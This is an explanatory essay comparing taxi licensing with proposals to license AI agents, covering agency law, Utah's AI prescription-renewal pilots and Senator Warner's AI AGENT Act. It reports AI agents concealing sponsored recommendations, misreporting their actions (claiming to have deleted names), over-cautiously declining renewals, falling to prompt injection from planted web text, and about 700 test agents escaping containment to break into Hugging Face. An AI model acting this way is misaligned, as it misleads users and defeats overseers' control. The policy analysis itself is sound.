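# Licensing AI agents that act for hire on behalf of the public

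## What for-hire licensing is, and what an AI agent for hire does

For-hire licensing is the set of rules a public authority uses to decide who may carry passengers for payment, and on what terms. London has had such rules since the 1630s, and most large cities now have some version of them. They cover taxis, which passengers can hail in the street, and cars booked in advance, including through ride-hailing companies such as Uber.

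An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as buying, booking, paying or negotiating. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) reports that Operator ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. The company that offers an agent is its provider, and the shop, bank or booking site where the agent acts is the platform.

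Taxi passengers and users of AI agents both hand a task to someone, or something, whose work they cannot easily check. Cities addressed this problem by requiring taxi drivers to hold licences. For AI agents, a legislature could require a licence for each agent, require one for the provider, or rely on existing contract, agency and consumer protection law.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Book me a quiet hotel near the conference centre in Lisbon for three nights, under €180 a night." A few minutes later she has a confirmation. Five things happened in between, and she saw little of any of them.

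The first was the instruction, which left out most of what she cares about. She did not mention cancellation terms, or whether she would pay €10 more for a much better room. The economists Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to the difficulty of writing a complete contract. They note that nobody can list their preferences over every feature of every possible choice, so the agent has to fill the gaps. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an AI system will often push whatever the user forgot to mention to an extreme value. The hotel may be near and cheap because it charges the full price for any change of plan. At this stage she also has little idea how good the agent is. Kolt compares her to an employer assessing a job candidate, who knows far more about his own competence than the employer does.

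The agent then searches some booking sites and skips others, and the user does not see which. She also does not normally see the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a provider or developer adds to her own. The agent processes everything it reads in the same way, so a line that an outsider plants on a web page can work as an instruction. This weakness is known as prompt injection. Cheong, Hua and colleagues report in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that such failures persist in deployed systems despite the defences that providers have added.

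When the agent picks a hotel, the user sees only the hotel it chose, so she cannot tell whether a commission influenced the choice. Some evidence supports this worry. Cheong and colleagues cite 2026 tests by Wu and others on 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They did so mainly by omission and slanted framing, which are harder to catch than a false statement.

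The total appears on her card statement, but the agent has also accepted the hotel's terms, which she has not read, and the charge may surprise her. In 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* let OpenAI's agent run errands for him and found that it had spent $31 on a dozen eggs, a case cited in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026). Running the agent also costs money. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of coding tasks in which the amount of text a model processed varied by up to thirty times between runs of the same task. Users who pay by the amount of text processed therefore cannot predict their bill, though users on a flat subscription will not notice the variation.

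Finally, the hotel's confirmation is a reliable enough record, but the agent's own account of what it did is much less reliable. If she asks why it chose this hotel, it will produce a plausible explanation, but experiments going back to 2023 show that such explanations can omit the factors that determined the answer. Cheong and colleagues describe one agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the working text of the session.

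A passenger in a metered taxi in a city she does not know cannot tell whether the driver took a longer route to avoid roadworks or to raise the fare. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot fully judge its quality even after receiving it. The Lisbon booking is also a credence good. The user will find out whether the room is quiet, but will probably never know whether a better one was available for less.

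The two cases differ in ways that matter for regulation. A passenger gets a new driver every time and will probably not meet him again, whereas a user tends to return to the same AI provider. That provider could therefore lose her business if she becomes dissatisfied, provided she finds out that the work was bad. But a dishonest driver overcharges one passenger at a time, while a provider can steer every booking its agents make that day with a single change to a system prompt.

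### Registration, certification and licence

In everyday speech "licensing" covers several arrangements that differ a good deal in what they forbid. The standard way of separating them comes from the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, distinguished three levels of control:

- Registration obliges people who do certain work to put their names on an official list. The authority may charge a fee, but it cannot turn anyone away.
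- Certification is a statement by an authority that a person has certain skills. People without the certificate may still do the work. Friedman's example was accountancy: in most American states anyone could practise, but only those who had passed a particular test could call themselves certified public accountants.
- A licence is permission without which the work is illegal. The applicant has to show competence or pass some test, and anyone who works without the licence risks a fine or jail.

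Private bodies can certify too, and Friedman thought they could do most of what was needed. He pointed to testing laboratories, the Good Housekeeping seal, and department stores that vet the goods they sell. But he conceded that private certifiers may supply less information than people would pay for, because they cannot easily stop a paying customer from passing it on.

Friedman opposed nearly all occupational licensing, even for doctors, but he gave taxi drivers as an example of an occupation where registration might be worth having. A driver who picks up a passenger at night is well placed to rob her. If the authority keeps a list of drivers and makes each one display an assigned number in his cab, the victim only has to remember the number to identify him. Registration is a remedy for theft and fraud, but it does nothing about honest drivers who are incompetent.

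The argument for full licensing that he took most seriously was harm to outsiders. An incompetent physician may start an epidemic among people who never hired him. He dismissed the more common argument, that customers need protection because they cannot judge for themselves. He replied that a certificate gives them the information they need, and that they should be free to choose someone without one.

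Friedman's reply assumes that the customer has time to check for a certificate. Someone hailing a cab in the rain takes the first one that stops, so a certificate helps her only if she can see it from the kerb. A person choosing an AI agent is closer to the customer Friedman had in mind, because she can compare providers before she commits to one. The two trades look more alike in the harm they can do to outsiders. A reckless driver endangers pedestrians, and an agent that reserves ten refundable rooms and cancels nine at the last minute imposes costs on hotels and other travellers. Those costs are mostly financial, though, so they make a weaker case for licensing than an epidemic or a car crash does.

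Friedman also expected the milder forms to grow into the stricter ones, because people already working in a trade push for the change. Taxi regulation in most big cities is at the strict end, because driving a cab without permission is an offence.

### Four kinds of for-hire rule

The conditions that usually come with a taxi licence fall into four kinds. Each kind has its own rationale, and a city can adopt any of them without the others.

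An entry exam tests a driver before his first fare. It may cover his knowledge of the streets or his driving, and authorities commonly add a medical check and a search for criminal convictions. Passengers need these checks because they cannot assess a driver at the kerb, and would already be in the car by the time they learned he was dangerous.

A cap limits the number of licences. The oldest reason for a cap is congestion. Each extra cab slows down everyone else on the road, and its owner does not compensate them for the delay. Defenders of caps add that when there are too many cabs, each driver earns too little to maintain his vehicle or drive with care. Friedman's objection to a similar argument from the medical profession applies to this second reason but does not address congestion. The profession's leaders argued during the Depression that overcrowding would drive doctors to unethical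 practices. Friedman found it extraordinary that they should say they "must be paid to be ethical", and saw little correlation between poverty and honesty.

A fare rule sets the price of a ride, or its maximum, and normally requires a meter. It protects visitors who, unlike the driver, do not know the going rate and cannot easily compare offers on the street. Booking by app considerably weakens this rationale, because passengers see the price before the ride and can quickly check a rival's.

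Customer protections are the duties that a driver or vehicle owner owes to passengers whatever the fare. Typical ones are a visible licence number, insurance, a duty not to turn passengers away without good reason, and an office that hears complaints. Passengers need these protections because they seldom meet the same driver twice. Unlike a restaurant, a cab driver at an airport has no regulars to lose by treating customers badly.

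### From hackney coaches to driverless cars

For-hire licensing began with caps on numbers. In 1636 Charles I issued a proclamation against the hackney coaches, the horse-drawn taxis of the time, that were blocking the streets of London and Westminster. The following year he allowed fifty licensed coachmen. Parliament set the limit at 400 coaches in 1662, and later Acts raised it to about a thousand by the end of the eighteenth century. The London Hackney Carriage Act of 1831 provided for the end of the limit, and London has not capped its taxis since.

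London instead added an exam, the Knowledge, which is usually dated to 1865. It tests candidates on the city's streets and landmarks, and most take years to prepare for it.

New York, by contrast, froze the number of taxi licences with the Haas Act of 1937, after unemployed men took to driving cabs during the Depression and fares collapsed. Owners could sell their licences, which became known as medallions, after the metal plate on the bonnet of the cab, and eventually became very expensive.

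| Rule | London taxis | New York yellow taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Entry exam | The Knowledge, typically years of study | A short course and a test |
| Cap | None since the 1830s | Medallions, limited since 1937 |
| Fare rule | Metered fares set by the transport authority | Metered fares set by the taxi commission |
| Customer protection | Visible licence number; no refusing a trip within set limits without good reason | Visible licence number; no refusing a trip within the city |

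Comparing the two cities helps distinguish rules that people tend to treat as one. London lets anyone who passes a very hard exam put another cab on the road, whereas in New York the exam is easy but medallions are scarce.

Ride-hailing disrupted both arrangements. Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010, using drivers who had no taxi licence. In 2013 California created a new legal category for such firms, the transportation network company. The state gave its permit to the company, which then had to check its own drivers. London already licensed pre-booked cars, their drivers and their operators under a 1998 Act.

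Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In August 2023 California's regulator allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Because there was no driver to examine, the regulator could only give the permit to the company.

### Whom the agent's actions bind

A human travel agent and an AI agent may do the same job, but their legal standing differs. The human is an agent under agency law, the mostly judge-made law about people who act for others. The usual US reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines agency as arising when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents.

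The agency relationship determines, among other things, when the agent's acts bind the principal, which depends on the agent's authority. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, give the example of an assistant whose boss tells him at three in the afternoon to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. He probably had the authority, because the test is what he could reasonably believe his boss wanted, and she had stressed urgency and said nothing about cost.

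The relationship also imposes duties. The most important here is the duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to put the principal's interests ahead of his own. A broker who takes a secret commission breaches this duty and may have to hand over the money, lose his fee and pay punitive damages.

An agency relationship requires two persons, meaning holders of legal rights and duties. According to the *Restatement*, as quoted in Dalton Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent." The *Restatement* treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", as it does animals and inanimate objects. The passage describes programs "at present", and Powell wants courts to use that qualification to recognise autonomous systems as persons. Desai and Riedl disagree. They argue that software cannot consent to a relationship,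 and that the penalties that keep human agents honest do not work on software, which does not fear them.

The Lisbon booking can still be a valid contract. American legislatures addressed this question a quarter of a century ago, with much simpler programs in mind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. It has rules for "electronic agents", a term broad enough to cover today's AI agents. The Massachusetts version (*Automated transactions; contracts*, on the Massachusetts General Court's site) allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A federal statute of 2000 (U.S. Code, 2004) also protects contracts made through electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to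 be bound".

So the contract normally binds the user. English lawyers reach a similar result more directly. *Artificial acceptance*, by the law firm Cripps, describes an AI system as an instrument through which the user acts, and concludes that she is bound by terms it accepts for her if the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. The hard cases will be about whether a purchase was the user's act at all, which is far from obvious if hostile text on a web page caused it.

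Much also depends on whose agent it is. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, gives the example of a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book her a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. Legally she is at best the third party, the person on the other side of the deal, even though the agent seems to be working for her. In such cases the business is responsible for its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. In Britain, guidance issued in March 2026 by the CMA, the competition authority, makes a business responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*).

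Even when an AI agent really does work for the user, the software cannot be her legal agent, but the company that provides it might be. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* compares that company to an estate agent who negotiates for a home buyer. A user who sued could argue that the provider had taken on that role, and a court would probably look at how she had set up the software, what terms she had accepted, and what the provider had led merchants to believe. If the court agreed with her, the provider would owe her a duty of loyalty. Some providers' terms of service already state that an agency relationship exists. Other providers have reason to avoid the label because it brings heavy duties.

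*Agents Aren't Agents* treats the provider as the only plausible candidate for the role, but suggests that users would gain little from it. Parties can modify agency duties by contract, and providers' terms commonly send disputes to arbitration, bar class actions and cap liability. Members of licensed professions, unlike most AI services, have some duties that no contract can remove. A taxi driver in London or New York, for example, cannot have a passenger sign away the metered fare.

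## The case for licensing each agent before it acts for the public

A licence can require a test as well as impose duties that no contract can remove. Supporters of licensing every AI agent want each one tested before any user relies on it.

Their argument begins with the user in the Lisbon example, who could not judge the agent beforehand. Friedman would have given her a certificate to go by and left the choice to her. That is good enough when a bad choice means a noisy night, but less so when an agent can send her savings to a fraudster, miss a visa deadline, or renew a drug that reacts dangerously with another she takes, because she cannot undo the harm.

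Suing the provider is the usual alternative, but a user would first have to know that something went wrong and have lost enough to justify a claim. Suppose an agent favours hotels that pay commission, and this costs users an average of €8 a booking. Over two million bookings they lose €16 million, yet nobody has a reason to sue over €8, and many providers' terms bar class actions. The law is also unsettled, mostly because nobody has brought a case that would require courts to decide. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello explains that it is unclear whether a company whose AI renews prescriptions is responsible for mistakes as a doctor would be.

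A test before release does not depend on victims noticing that they were harmed. It could also cost little per person protected. A city has to examine every taxi driver separately, but a single test of an agent could protect everyone who uses it, as long as its copies and updates behave like the version that passed.

### Treating clinical AI like a clinician

The most developed proposals come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently clears medical AI as a type of device, and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*). But a general-purpose model can do many tasks that no one listed when it was approved. Responsibility is also harder to trace, according to a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health institute where Bressman is a fellow. One company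 may build the model, a second adapt it, and a third supply the plug-ins.

Bressman and his co-authors would therefore license AI much as doctors and nurses are licensed. A system would first take "AI national board examinations" in each skill it needs, then work under supervision in accredited centres, as new doctors do in a residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could narrow those permissions. The system would retake updated exams every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence.

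The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system's mistakes while it held a restricted licence or did higher-risk work. As the system gained independence in lower-risk work, the developer would become liable. This would give developers a reason not to seek more autonomy than their product can handle.

In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the approach in the medical journal *JAMA* and proposed a pass mark. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. This is stricter than the standard for humans, many of whom pass with scores below the median. High scores may not predict good work with patients.

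Bergman's example is an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. After the exam, it would treat a set number of patients there while human clinicians reviewed its cases. It might then receive a licence to take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years.

The licence in this example covers one model, in one clinic, for one set of tasks. Bergman wants it to be that specific because a tool that does well in its vendor's tests may do badly with a particular hospital's patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a case where good reports from the vendor did not guarantee good performance in hospitals. The drawback is that a provider whose model worked in 500 clinics would need a separate licence for each, supported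 by local evidence.

### Utah's trial with prescription renewals

Utah has come closest to trying this. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product under supervision. To do so, the office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the company's industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page.

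In January 2026 the health technology company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in the state. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which despite its title carries the parties' signatures, provides for three phases of review:

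- For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after the AI has made it.
- After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new prescription or change a treatment plan. Doctronic has to send the state monthly reports and disclose any complaint or harm it learns of. The agreement runs for 12 months and may be extended once, by up to 12 more. The office can end it at any time for any reason.

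Legally, this is a waiver held by the company, and the agreement states that it is not an endorsement. Bressman nevertheless told the Associated Press that the state had crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license" (carried by ABC News as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In practice he has a point, because the renewals would break state law without the waiver, which covers one system doing one job.

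The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

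The early results are encouraging but limited. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious 31% of the time. The doctors work for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The Utah office said in a spring update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

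Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists how often the AI matches doctors' decisions as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah did set pass marks in its second pilot, with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs for stable patients. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fail that test, although the two pilots may not measure agreement the same way.

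Even a system that passed might not be safe. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that an AI can work independently across real patient populations. For example, a fault that affects one case in a thousand has a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250 cases and a 29% chance of not appearing in all 1,250. A supervised period catches common errors, so the monthly checks have to catch rare ones.

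### Who or what would hold the licence

Outside medicine, the proposals are less detailed, and they differ on who or what is licensed. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, the futurist Sinead Bovell proposes requiring a licence for agents that spend money, sign contracts or move financial assets. A body she calls BISA, modelled on the card company Visa, would issue it. The agent would carry the licence, but its user would first have to prove to BISA that she is a legal person, and the licence could be traced to her. An airline would have to check that the licence was valid before selling the agent a ticket. BISA could revoke the licence for fraud and would shut down a hacked agent. A business would tie its higher-risk agents to a single corporate licence.

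Bovell's scheme is much like the numbered list of cab drivers that Friedman was prepared to accept. It would help trace a fraudulent agent, but it doesn't test whether the agent books well. If the agent picks the wrong flight, Bovell would hold the user responsible, as users are for purchases on their credit cards. The scheme would not help the user in Lisbon tell whether a commission had influenced the choice of hotel.

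An "AI driver's licence" would license the user, who would take an online course of perhaps five to twelve hours and pass a test before using an advanced AI system. An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and companies offering such systems would have to check that their customers had one. This could reduce careless or malicious use. It makes little sense as protection for the user, because it tests her instead of the agent, and no course would enable her to see the hotels that her agent had left out.

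*Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a law journal article that proposes licensing the people who build commercial AI products. Like doctors, they would owe the public a duty that outranked their employer's interests. An engineer who could lose a licence might refuse to build an agent that hides commissions. Schneier saw the appeal but doubted it was feasible. Licensing engineers also wouldn't cover someone in the marketing department, who could later change the agent's instructions.

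Only a clinical-style agent licence requires testing the software that does the work. Some lawmakers want to go further and treat the software as a professional. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for US states, would recognise autonomous AI as "an independent, new class of healthcare provider".

### A staged licence for a travel-booking agent

The same stages could apply to the agent that booked the hotel in Lisbon. In the table below, the numbers of reviewed bookings and the agreement rates come from Utah's pilots, and the other figures are illustrative.

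| Stage | What the agent has to show | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | On 500 unseen tasks on mock booking sites, it does at least as well as the median human travel agent, stays within every budget and ignores instructions planted on web pages | Nothing for real customers |
| Review before payment | Reviewers agree with more than 98% of its first 250 choices | Propose bookings for a reviewer to approve |
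| Review after payment | Reviewers agree with more than 99% of the next 1,000 | Make bookings that the user can still cancel free of charge |
| Licence | It passes monthly spot checks and a new exam each year | Book flights and hotels up to €1,000 a trip |

Medicine already has a licensing exam, with scores from thousands of recent candidates. For travel, someone would have to write the exam, and the regulator would need to pay human travel agents to attempt the same tasks for comparison. The reviewers would also need a record of every offer the AI agent found, including those it rejected. They could then compare the hotel the user got with the ones she might have had, which she can't do herself.

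At five minutes a booking, reviewing 1,250 bookings would take about 104 hours, which even a small company could manage. The monthly checks would need a different design from Utah's, because reviewing 5% of a million monthly bookings would take more than 4,000 hours. The regulator would do better to set a fixed sample size, since a random sample of a few thousand gives nearly the same accuracy whether the agent makes a hundred thousand bookings or ten million.

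Once licensed, the agent could book the three nights in Lisbon without asking the user, since they cost at most €540. It would have to ask her before paying more than €200 for anything non-refundable. It could not take out a loan for her or pay by bank transfer, because those tasks fall outside its scope.

The licence would lapse after a year unless the agent passed a new exam. The regulator could revoke it earlier if the agent worked outside its scope or concealed sponsored results, or if the provider withheld complaints. If a hostile web page took control of the agent during a live booking, the regulator would need to suspend the agent at once, because the same page could take control of every other user's agent. A fall in the agreement rate might justify only probation or a lower spending limit.

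### Matching the licence to the stakes

Most of what agents do is too trivial to require a licence. Licensing every task like comparing train times or adding a dental appointment to a calendar would cost far more than the mistakes it prevented.

Supporters can reply that the scope of licensing should depend on how much harm an agent could do. Bovell exempts agents that fill in forms or help debug code. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), another model bill, distinguishes AI that only provides information from AI that acts autonomously, and sorts medical conditions into risk tiers from preventive to critical.

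Utah has applied the principle drug by drug. Its list left out injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, and outside experts had more drugs removed before the launch. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards criticised the list, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed in May 2026 to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding and recent or planned procedures before each refill, with any worrying answer sending the case to a doctor. In October the state loosened its limits by letting another company's AI write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

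In the same memorandum, the office warned against setting conditions too high. Critics wanted Doctronic's AI to see each patient's full medical record. The office conceded that full records matter most for chronic illness, which is what the pilot treats. But it recommended encouraging access to them without requiring it, partly because around 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut out the people the service could help most. It also noted that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills without seeing the full record.

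Stakes are harder to measure in shopping and travel, where small losses can add up. The €8 overcharge on a hotel room would fall below any sensible limit for a single transaction, even though users lost €16 million in total. A regulator that looked only at the size of each purchase would exempt agents that cause this kind of harm, which lawsuits handle worst. It would also need a threshold based on how many people use the agent or how much they spend through it. A student's booking tool with 200 users might then only have to register, while an agent with ten million users would need a licence to do the same job.

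## The case for licensing the company behind the agent

In 2013, growing numbers of people in California were carrying passengers in their own cars through Uber, Lyft and Sidecar. The California Public Utilities Commission, which already regulated limousines, required the company behind each app to get a permit, rather than examining and licensing each driver as cities did with taxi drivers.

Under the commission's Decision 13-09-045, a company had to check every driver's criminal and driving record, run a training programme, inspect each car on 19 points and suspend drivers whom passengers reported as drunk or drugged. It also had to insure rides for at least $1 million per incident. Drivers needed only an ordinary driving licence and the company's approval. The commission rejected Uber's argument that it was a technology company and not a transport company. Providers of AI agents could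 make the same argument.

### Why the company and not the agent

A provider chooses the model its agent runs on, writes the system prompt and receives any commission. It also has money to lose, whereas software, as Desai and Riedl pointed out, does not fear penalties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Revoking the agents' licences, if they had held any, would not have punished anyone, but a regulator could fine OpenAI or order it to change how it tests.

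The regulator would also have fewer licence holders to watch. California's commission dealt with a handful of companies, while San Francisco alone soon had tens of thousands of drivers. With AI agents, much of the work saved would be retesting after updates. The travel-booking agent in the previous section might need a new exam whenever its provider changed the model if it held its own licence. A company's duty not to conceal sponsored results would apply to the new model from its first day, without another application.

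A company licence gives little information about how well the current version of the agent works, and it relies on the company to do the checking. In 2015 the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles alleged that 25 drivers with criminal records, including a convicted murderer, had passed Uber's checks. The following year Uber agreed to pay at least $10 million to settle their suit over its safety claims. Although the checks had apparently failed, the prosecutors still had a single company to sue.

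### The AI AGENT Act, clause by clause

The most detailed American proposal of this kind is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. He is the only sponsor listed in the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law.

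The introduced bill and the draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), are both 25 pages long and cite the same statutes. Their main parts also match, going by Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the bill. The finer details here come from the draft, and Warner may have changed some of them before July.

The draft would let a user appoint an agent to shop, post and change account settings for her on any large platform "on the same terms as a user". It defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The user's permission would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The idea builds on the ACCESS Act, an earlier bill that Warner has introduced since 2019. That bill would let people appoint a third party to manage their social media accounts, according to a press release from the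 Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).

The AI AGENT Act would require a provider to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents could use a large platform's interface. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* explains that registration should keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", a personality quiz that harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

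Under the draft, the FTC may let a provider register by declaring that it meets the terms. The FTC or a private certifier must then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The agent can apparently work in the meantime, because the draft requires only that the provider register before the agent gains access. The draft does not specify what the evaluation involves or what happens to a provider that does badly. The section-by-section summary refers to evaluating the agents themselves, which would be far more demanding than checking a provider's declaration.

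The FTC could recognise private bodies that publish standards at least as strict as the Act's duties and periodically assess agents against them. A provider with a current certificate would have a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning that in a dispute the FTC would assume the provider had obeyed the Act and would need evidence to show otherwise. Certification would be voluntary, but this presumption would give providers a reason to pay for it.

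**Duties.** The draft requires an agent to:

- keep the user's data secure, and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale;
- avoid benefiting itself at her expense, causing her foreseeable harm, or departing from her instructions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her on request;
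- get her express permission before passing its authority to an agent or AI system that another company operates.

These duties resemble those of a human agent, but the user would not have to prove that an agency relationship existed. Powell disagrees with Desai and Riedl about whether software can be an agent in law, but the duties would apply whichever side is right. The drafting is awkward because it places the duties on the software. The provider has a separate duty to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the agents' violations count against the provider when they form "a pattern or practice". Another clause allows deregistration when an agent "has violated" the duties, so it is unclear whether one breach would be enough.

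The last duty could cause trouble for small providers. Many build their agents on a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google operates. If sending each step of a task to that model counts as passing on authority, the provider would need the user's express permission just to run its product normally.

A provider could not remove these duties by contract, terms of service or any form of user consent, just as taxi passengers cannot sign away the metered fare. A user who wanted to trade her shopping data for a free agent therefore could not do so, and Friedman would have objected to that restriction. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers away from behavioural advertising and towards subscriptions and flat fees.

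The FTC could deregister a provider if the provider or its agents breached the duties. The draft allows platforms to block an unregistered provider's agents but does not require them to.

Large platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to offer competitors a "functionally equivalent" interface. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who could bring her own agent to the site. If she used Alexa instead, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served her interests.

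Platforms would keep some control. They could charge heavy users a fee proportional to the cost of serving them and set security standards, which they would have to file with the FTC. A platform that rejected an agent on security grounds would have to explain why and report the decision. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem, a figure still provisional in the draft, and could appeal to the FTC. Disputes seem likely. Goodman notes that the European Union has found similar rules difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple.

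Equal access makes registration attractive. A New York medallion is valuable because it lets a cab pick up passengers who hail it in the street, and a place on the FTC's register would similarly let an agent use the largest shops and booking sites. An agent that worked only on small sites would not need to register. In Friedman's terms, the scheme starts as registration and becomes a licence to work on large platforms once the FTC can remove a provider from the list.

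### One purchase under the bill

Suppose a user wants a coffee machine for under $150 by Friday, and appoints an agent to buy one on a marketplace with 100 million American customers. The agent's provider has registered with the FTC by declaring that it meets the terms.

She authorises the agent to spend up to $150 on household goods. The marketplace checks that her permission is genuine and that the provider is on the register. It must then give the agent the same access to its listings as it would give her.

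The agent buys a machine for $139 and records the purchase. The user does not know that another seller on the site had the same model for $119 with the same delivery date. The first seller, however, pays the provider a commission of 8%, or about $11.

This looks like a breach. The draft forbids conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user" (a custodial user agent is its term for an AI agent). The provider's lawyers probably could not defeat the claim by arguing that the commission went to the company and not to the software, because the purchase also caused foreseeable harm and defied her reasonable expectations. The commission alone might be lawful. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner suggests in its summary that an agent could earn money from affiliate links, as long as it did not put its own interests ahead of the user's.

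She is unlikely to discover the breach from the agent's records. The draft requires records of "actions taken", which need not include the offers the agent passed over. Goodman adds that nobody can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. But the marketplace can see both offers, and a rival provider or a journalist could give several agents the same request and compare their choices. Any of them could alert the FTC, and the draft gives users and platforms a formal complaints procedure.

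The provider might then claim that the agent had made an honest mistake, perhaps by inferring that she preferred the first seller's returns policy. Goodman warns that such a mistake may be hard to tell apart from self-dealing, and in a single purchase it probably is. Over thousands of purchases the difference should show, because honest mistakes would not consistently favour the sellers that pay commission.

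Suppose the FTC finds that the agent cost 500,000 users $20 each, or $10 million in total, while the provider earned about $5.6 million. That is clearly a pattern, so the provider is responsible. Under the draft, each affected user counts as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so the theoretical maximum is over $26 billion. No court would impose that, since the law requires judges to consider what a company can afford. But a penalty of only $12 per user would exceed what the provider earned.

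The FTC could also ask a court to order refunds. The draft bill gives users no right to sue under it, and it leaves open who bears the loss when an agent makes a genuine mistake.

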